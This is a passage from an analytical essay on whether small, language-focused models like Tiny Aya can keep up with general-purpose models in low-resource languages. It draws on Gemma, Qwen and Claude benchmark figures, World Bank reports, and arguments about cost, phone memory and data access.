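months. Interpolating between the two smallest models, a Gemma 4 with about 2.9 billion parameters would tie with Gemma 3 27B. That is a ninefold reduction in just under 13 months, so $T$ is about four months.

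Results for the Qwen family are similar. On *MuBench* (2025), a benchmark for 61 languages, Qwen3 14B beat Qwen2.5 32B on 10 of 12 tests, while Qwen3 8B scored slightly below the 32B model on 10 of the 12. Alibaba released the two generations seven months apart, which puts $T$, the time it takes for the model size needed for a given performance to halve, between 3.5 and 6 months. Progress on these multilingual tests seems to have been only slightly slower than on the English-language tests that Xiao and colleagues used to estimate 3.3 months.

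The Gemma estimate probably overstates the pace of improvement. Gemma 4 can reason at length before answering, which Gemma 3 was not built to do, so some of the gain may come from extra computation per answer. The "effective" parameter counts for the two smallest models also leave out some of the embeddings. In the Qwen comparison, the older, larger model stayed ahead only on MMLU and its harder variant, MMLU-Pro. Its lead was under a point on both, but it fits the earlier finding that newer models don't store more facts in the same number of parameters.

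Some of what looks like general progress in newer general-purpose models comes from their developers' work on languages, rather than simply from the models being newer. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, for example, Alibaba doubled the training text and quadrupled the number of languages.

If a focused model matches a general-purpose one $r$ times larger, and nobody updates the focused model, general-purpose models of its own size should catch up after about

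$$t = T \log_2 r$$

months. With $T = 4$, a match with a model 2.2 times larger, like Aya Expanse's with Llama, lasts less than five months. A match with a model eight times larger lasts a year. This is a projection from exam-style tests, and it assumes that general-purpose models improve as fast in the language concerned as they do on average. In a language their developers ignore, they may hardly improve at all.

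### Closed models, language by language

The strongest closed models now lose very little outside English on exam questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, part of its documentation for developers, covers four Claude models and 14 languages besides English. The test is Global MMLU, on which Tiny Aya averaged 44.9%. The table shows how far each model's score falls below its own score in English, as a percentage of the English score:

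| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Hindi | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Bengali | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Swahili | 0.8% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Yoruba | 1.5% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 13.0% |

Haiku is the lightest and cheapest of the four. From Fable to Haiku, the loss in Spanish rises from 0.2% to only 1.9%, but the loss in Yoruba rises from 1.5% to 13%. In this family, it is mostly the cheaper models that are weak in low-resource languages, and those are the models a small focused model competes with on cost.

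Expressing scores as percentages of the English score also makes the gaps look smaller than they would to a user. If Haiku scored 90% in English, it would score 78.3% in Yoruba, so its error rate would more than double, from 10% to 21.7%.

Anthropic gives no absolute scores there, but Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark* gives them for models from early 2026, using an index that includes a shorter version of Global MMLU. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average across languages, 93. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 92, three points below its English score of 95. The top five models were within two points of each other, which suggests that the test has become too easy to rank them. Google has since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists Gemini 4 Argon.

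Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* covers an older OpenAI model, GPT-5 from 2025, which OpenAI tested on MMLU in 13 languages. The thinking version scored slightly lower than o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, in Arabic and four large European languages, and marginally higher in the other eight, including Swahili and Yoruba. The version without extended thinking scored marginally lower than o3 in all 13. A new generation doesn't automatically improve on the last in every language, although these scores may already have been close to the maximum.

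The knowledge gap between these systems and Tiny Aya is large enough to be clear even without a side-by-side test. Fable 5.2's Yoruba score would be as low as Tiny Aya's average only if its English score were below 46%. Anthropic let its models think for as long as they could, whereas Salamanca and colleagues allowed no extended thinking. That difference could explain part of the gap, but hardly most of it.

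Open-ended answers need to be judged separately, because a model can pick the right option in Yoruba without being able to write good Yoruba. Salamanca and colleagues compared Tiny Aya's answers only with those of models close to its own size, so their study doesn't show how Zulu or Welsh speakers would rate them against Fable's. The studies described earlier compare a small specialist directly with current large systems only in translation, where Tencent's 7-billion-parameter model tied with Kimi K3.1 Pro when neither used extra reasoning.

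### The World Bank's figures

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), published in August, reports a much larger gap between languages than Anthropic's table does. It puts the average accuracy gap between high-resource languages (English and French) and 16 African languages at about 45 percentage points on tests of language understanding, mathematics and knowledge. Going by Anthropic's table, the loss for Fable 5.2 in Yoruba can't be more than 1.5 points.

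Both figures can be right. The World Bank's figure comes from earlier research and averages all the models in it, including weak ones. Anthropic's figure covers its own current models at maximum effort, on multiple-choice questions in just two African languages. Neither figure would be a good guide to how well a cheap 2026 model handles Oromo.

The same report states that ChatGPT recognises only 10% to 20% of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people in Nigeria speak. The report doesn't name the version of ChatGPT, and models change quickly, so the figure is hard to use.

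The evidence on dialects is more worrying, because counts of supported languages don't reveal the problem. When researchers replaced a single key word in a formal Arabic sentence with its Egyptian equivalent, one leading model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65%, and another's from 90% to about 55%. Focused models don't obviously handle dialects better. Tiny Aya also lists Arabic as one language, and its makers write that their data and tools could not reliably separate regional varieties such as Brazilian and European Portuguese.

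A second World Bank publication from that month, *How well does AI speak your language?*, compares the number of speakers of each language with the number of web addresses in it. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have few. The comparison measures the supply of text and does not test any model.

Nayyar, of the World Bank, told The National (2026) that models trained from scratch on local languages now perform better in those languages than "some of the other models". MORENA's text-prediction results fit that description, but outperforming some other models is an easy standard to meet.

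### The case that scale will absorb language focus

Yu and colleagues' African-language experiments allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain from specialized training a new model generation achieves without it. Training on African text raised Qwen3 4B's average score by 23.4 points. Without such training, Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5 4B scored 14.5 points higher than the original Qwen3 4B, which is 62% of that gain, and another generation with the same improvement would make up the rest.

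General-purpose developers can also copy whatever works, from better multilingual tuning data to broader vocabularies, and Alibaba has already enlarged Qwen's vocabulary.

Low cost is a weaker reason to choose a small model than it used to be. According to the World Bank's report, processing a million tokens with a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 in late 2024. People who can't afford a large model's quality today may be able to afford it later.

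Mixture-of-experts models further weaken the argument that small models need less computation. Gemma 4 26B-A4B needs only about 13% more computation per token than Tiny Aya, while storing seven and a half times as many parameters. Adding experts also nearly removed the curse of multilinguality in Dag and colleagues' experiments. On a server, where many users share the same memory, a developer with a fixed computing budget could reasonably choose the general-purpose model.

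### The case for a small focused model

In the same African results, Qwen3 4B with African-language training still scored about nine points higher than the untrained Qwen3.5 4B, which is a full generation newer. The same training raised Qwen3.5 4B to 57.1, above the trained Qwen3 4B. A developer who repeats the training on each new base model therefore benefits from general progress as well as the language gain, though that gain may keep shrinking. The formula for how long a match lasts assumes that nobody repeats the training.

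On a phone, memory matters more than computation per token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B would take up about 12.6 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, while Tiny Aya's preferred compressed version takes up 2.14 gigabytes. The realistic alternatives to Tiny Aya on a phone are other small models, such as Gemma 4 E2B or Qwen3.5 4B. If Anthropic's models are typical, small general-purpose models lose more performance than larger ones in languages like Yoruba.

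Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, add an economic argument for models that run on the device. In low-income countries, a 5-gigabyte mobile data package would take up nearly half of what a household has left after buying food. But downloading Tiny Aya would use more than 40% of that package, while a written answer from an online model uses only a few kilobytes, so it is doubtful that running the model locally saves money for text. Doing so helps most when people have no connection or don't want to send their questions to a company abroad. It also requires a fairly recent smartphone, and the World Bank's report shows that many people in developing countries own a mobile phone but not a smartphone.

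Focused developers also have an advantage in languages that large developers neglect, because for many of these languages a local group can find material that no web crawl will collect. Even 201 languages and dialects is a small share of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. In Malawi, a partnership between the World Bank and a national research network signed 15 agreements with media houses and government agencies, which increased the supply of good Chichewa audio from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at an estimated cost of under $10 an hour. The recordings would need transcribing before a text model could learn from them, but they suggest that data is scarce partly because existing archives are inaccessible.

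Small focused models still depend on large developers for access to open models. Yu and colleagues built on open models, and all three of Tiny Aya's teacher models were open. According to the World Bank's report, the open share of notable new models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025, and Meta released its recent Muse Spark as a closed model. Existing open models will stay open, but a specialist who lost access to current base models would no longer benefit from general progress and would have to rely on language focus alone.
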